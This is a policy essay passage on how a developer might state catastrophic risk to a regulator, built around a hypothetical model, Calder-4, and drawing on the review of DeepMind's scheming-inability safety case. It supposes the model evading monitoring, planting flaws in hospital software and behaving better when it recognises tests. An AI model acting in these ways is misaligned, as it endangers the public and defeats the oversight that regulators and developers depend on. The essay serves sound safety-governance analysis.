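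The claim should next state which system it covers, how that system is used and for what period. Calder's claim covers the version it sells to businesses, with its present tools and safeguards, from January to June 2027. The regulator can then see when the claim stops applying, such as when Calder gives the model access to email. By contrast, DeepMind's reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Calder should also count harm that appears after June if the model caused it during the period. Otherwise the company could ignore a flaw that the model plants in hospital software in June and that shuts down wards in August.

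Calder asks ten experts, four of them from outside the company, to estimate the risk separately. Eight give figures between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200, and the median is 1 in 2,000. One expert near the median puts the chance that Calder-4 gets past its safeguards and attacks something important at 1 in 100, and the chance that such an attack crosses the threshold at 1 in 50. Multiplying these gives 2 in 10,000. The expert also sees a 3% chance that the safety argument is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, which adds 3 in 10,000. The total is 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000, and more than half of it comes from doubt about the argument.

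Because Calder gives a number instead of calling the risk "low", the regulator can compare it with a limit. A chance of 1 in 2,000 over six months is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is a hundred times the British nuclear regulator's limit for an accident that kills 100 or more people. The two figures cover different harms, since Calder's includes costly attacks that kill nobody.

In a separate sentence, Calder describes the evidence as weak because it comes mostly from the company's own tests. Knowing this helps the regulator choose a remedy. If the evidence were strong, more tests would hardly change the estimate, and only better safeguards or narrower use would reduce the risk. Since it is weak, the regulator can delay the release until someone has tested the model properly.

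Calder assumes that monitoring covers every customer and that nobody steals the model. An inspector can check the monitoring and test the security. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters showed that such checks are worth doing.

Calder also admits that it hasn't examined how Calder-4 might behave alongside other companies' agents. The regulator can order Calder to study this, or forbid using Calder-4 with those agents until it has. Calder can't list routes to harm that nobody has thought of, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for them. The experts' allowance for a faulty argument is a rough way to include such routes in the estimate.

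The most serious open doubt is that Calder-4 may recognise tests and behave better during them. Once Calder has admitted this doubt, the regulator can make approval depend on resolving it. DeepMind listed doubts about its own safety case but, as its reviewers complained, did not estimate how much risk those doubts added or explain why that risk was acceptable.

One outside expert takes that doubt much more seriously than the others and puts the overall chance at 1 in 20. The median doesn't reflect this estimate, which alone brings the average of the ten to at least 1 in 200, ten times the median. The regulator should therefore see both the estimate and the reason for it. The regulator also needs to know that Calder's outside reviewers saw the test records but not the training data, so they can't have found problems in that data.

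Calder promises to suspend the model and revise the estimate if the model gets around monitoring even once. DeepMind's reviewers wanted a condition of this kind because developers are working to give their models many of the abilities that would undermine a safety argument. Because the condition is in writing, the regulator doesn't have to negotiate over what counts as a warning after one has appeared.

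Finally, Calder names its chief executive as the person who accepts the risk for the company, and leaves the regulator to decide for the public. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes testing whether people in that role can explain and challenge the safety case, and asking them to list what they don't understand. The officials who signed off the Nimrod's safety case did so during a slide presentation, and would probably have failed such a test. A regulator could do much the same test in an interview.

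### The finished statement

The whole statement fits in under 200 words:

> This statement covers the version of Calder-4 that we sell to businesses, with its present tools and safeguards, from January to June 2027. It concerns the chance that an unauthorised action by the model in that period leads, then or later, to an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Ten experts, four from outside Calder, estimated this chance separately. The median was 1 in 2,000, and eight of the estimates were between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200. One outside expert put the chance at 1 in 20 because Calder-4 may recognise tests and behave better in them. We have no separate estimate for human extinction. The evidence is weak and comes mostly from our own tests. Outside reviewers saw our test records but not our training data. We assume that monitoring covers every customer and that nobody steals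 the model, and we have not examined how it behaves alongside other companies' agents. If Calder-4 gets around monitoring even once, we will suspend it and revise this estimate. Our chief executive, Maria Lund, accepts this risk for Calder, but the regulator must decide whether to accept it for the public.

At a hearing, Lund could say:

"With Calder-4's current safeguards, we estimate about a 1 in 2,000 chance that it will do something without permission in the next six months that leads to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. We base this estimate mostly on our own tests, and one of the ten experts we asked put the chance at 1 in 20."

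This breaks the American intelligence rule that likelihood and confidence belong in separate sentences. But Lund says where the estimate came from instead of calling it "low confidence", which should prevent the worst of the confusion. A headline will probably quote only one of the two figures, and she can't control which.

### Objections

Calder can defend giving a figure of 1 in 2,000 instead of the word "low" because, as forecasters argue, the word is a guess too, and a range with a hundredfold spread hardly looks exact. That doesn't make the number reliable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and look more exact than they are. The range shows how far most of the experts disagree, and the true risk could lie outside it. A regulator can reasonably note that even the lower end is ten times the nuclear limit, but it shouldn't use the figures to choose between this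 model and another at 1 in 3,000.

Numerical estimates can also draw attention away from dangers that haven't been quantified. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this can happen when regulators rely on probabilities alone. Calder partly avoids this by listing the route it hasn't examined beside the estimate, but a busy reader may still overlook that route.

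A related worry is that people who have seen 1 in 2,000 may anchor on it and judge everything else by it, as happened with the 2007 sea-level range. To avoid this, DeepMind's reviewers suggest estimating the residual risk before reading the developer's figure. A regulator has time to do that, but a legislator who hears one sentence at a hearing doesn't. The objection therefore still applies to hearings, although a legislator who gets no figure from Calder may anchor on a worse one from somebody else.

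Calder's lawyers will dislike the sentence about recognising tests, because after an accident a plaintiff could quote it to show that the company knew about the problem. The best reply is that hiding a known doubt would look worse if it came out in court, and that California law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. But vague wording may still be legally safer, so the objection holds until regulators require the same detail from every company.

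Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding a statement like Calder's, since little in it would help an attacker, though some of the evidence behind it might. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers disclose that such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. That answers the objection to the statement but doesn't settle how much evidence to publish, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from it and companies often redact it to prevent that. Regulators could treat lessons about safety differently from lessons about capabilities. A report on how monitoring failed helps competitors make their models safer, while details of how AI speeds up research help them build more powerful ones.

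None of these replies changes the fact that Calder chose the harm, the experts and the tests. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external assessments, the developer picks and pays the assessor, defines the scope and may be able to veto a negative result. Truly independent review need not take much time. The six outside reviewers of DeepMind's work each spent about one day a week on it for three months, with little help from the company, and found serious gaps, although they could examine only what DeepMind had published.

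*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside or government agency, not the developer, estimate the risk. The agency would run AI forecasting models that could read every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. These models would forecast specific disasters up to a year ahead, and their forecasts could trigger regulation. The forecasting models might share the flaws of the models they assess, and nobody could check their calibration on catastrophes that haven't happened. A system with access to every developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for thieves. Even so, the forecast would no longer come from a company with a financial interest in selling the model.

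The objection to self-assessment still holds because Calder chooses the experts and the tests. Until someone else chooses them, a regulator should treat 1 in 2,000 as the estimate of a company that wants its model approved.
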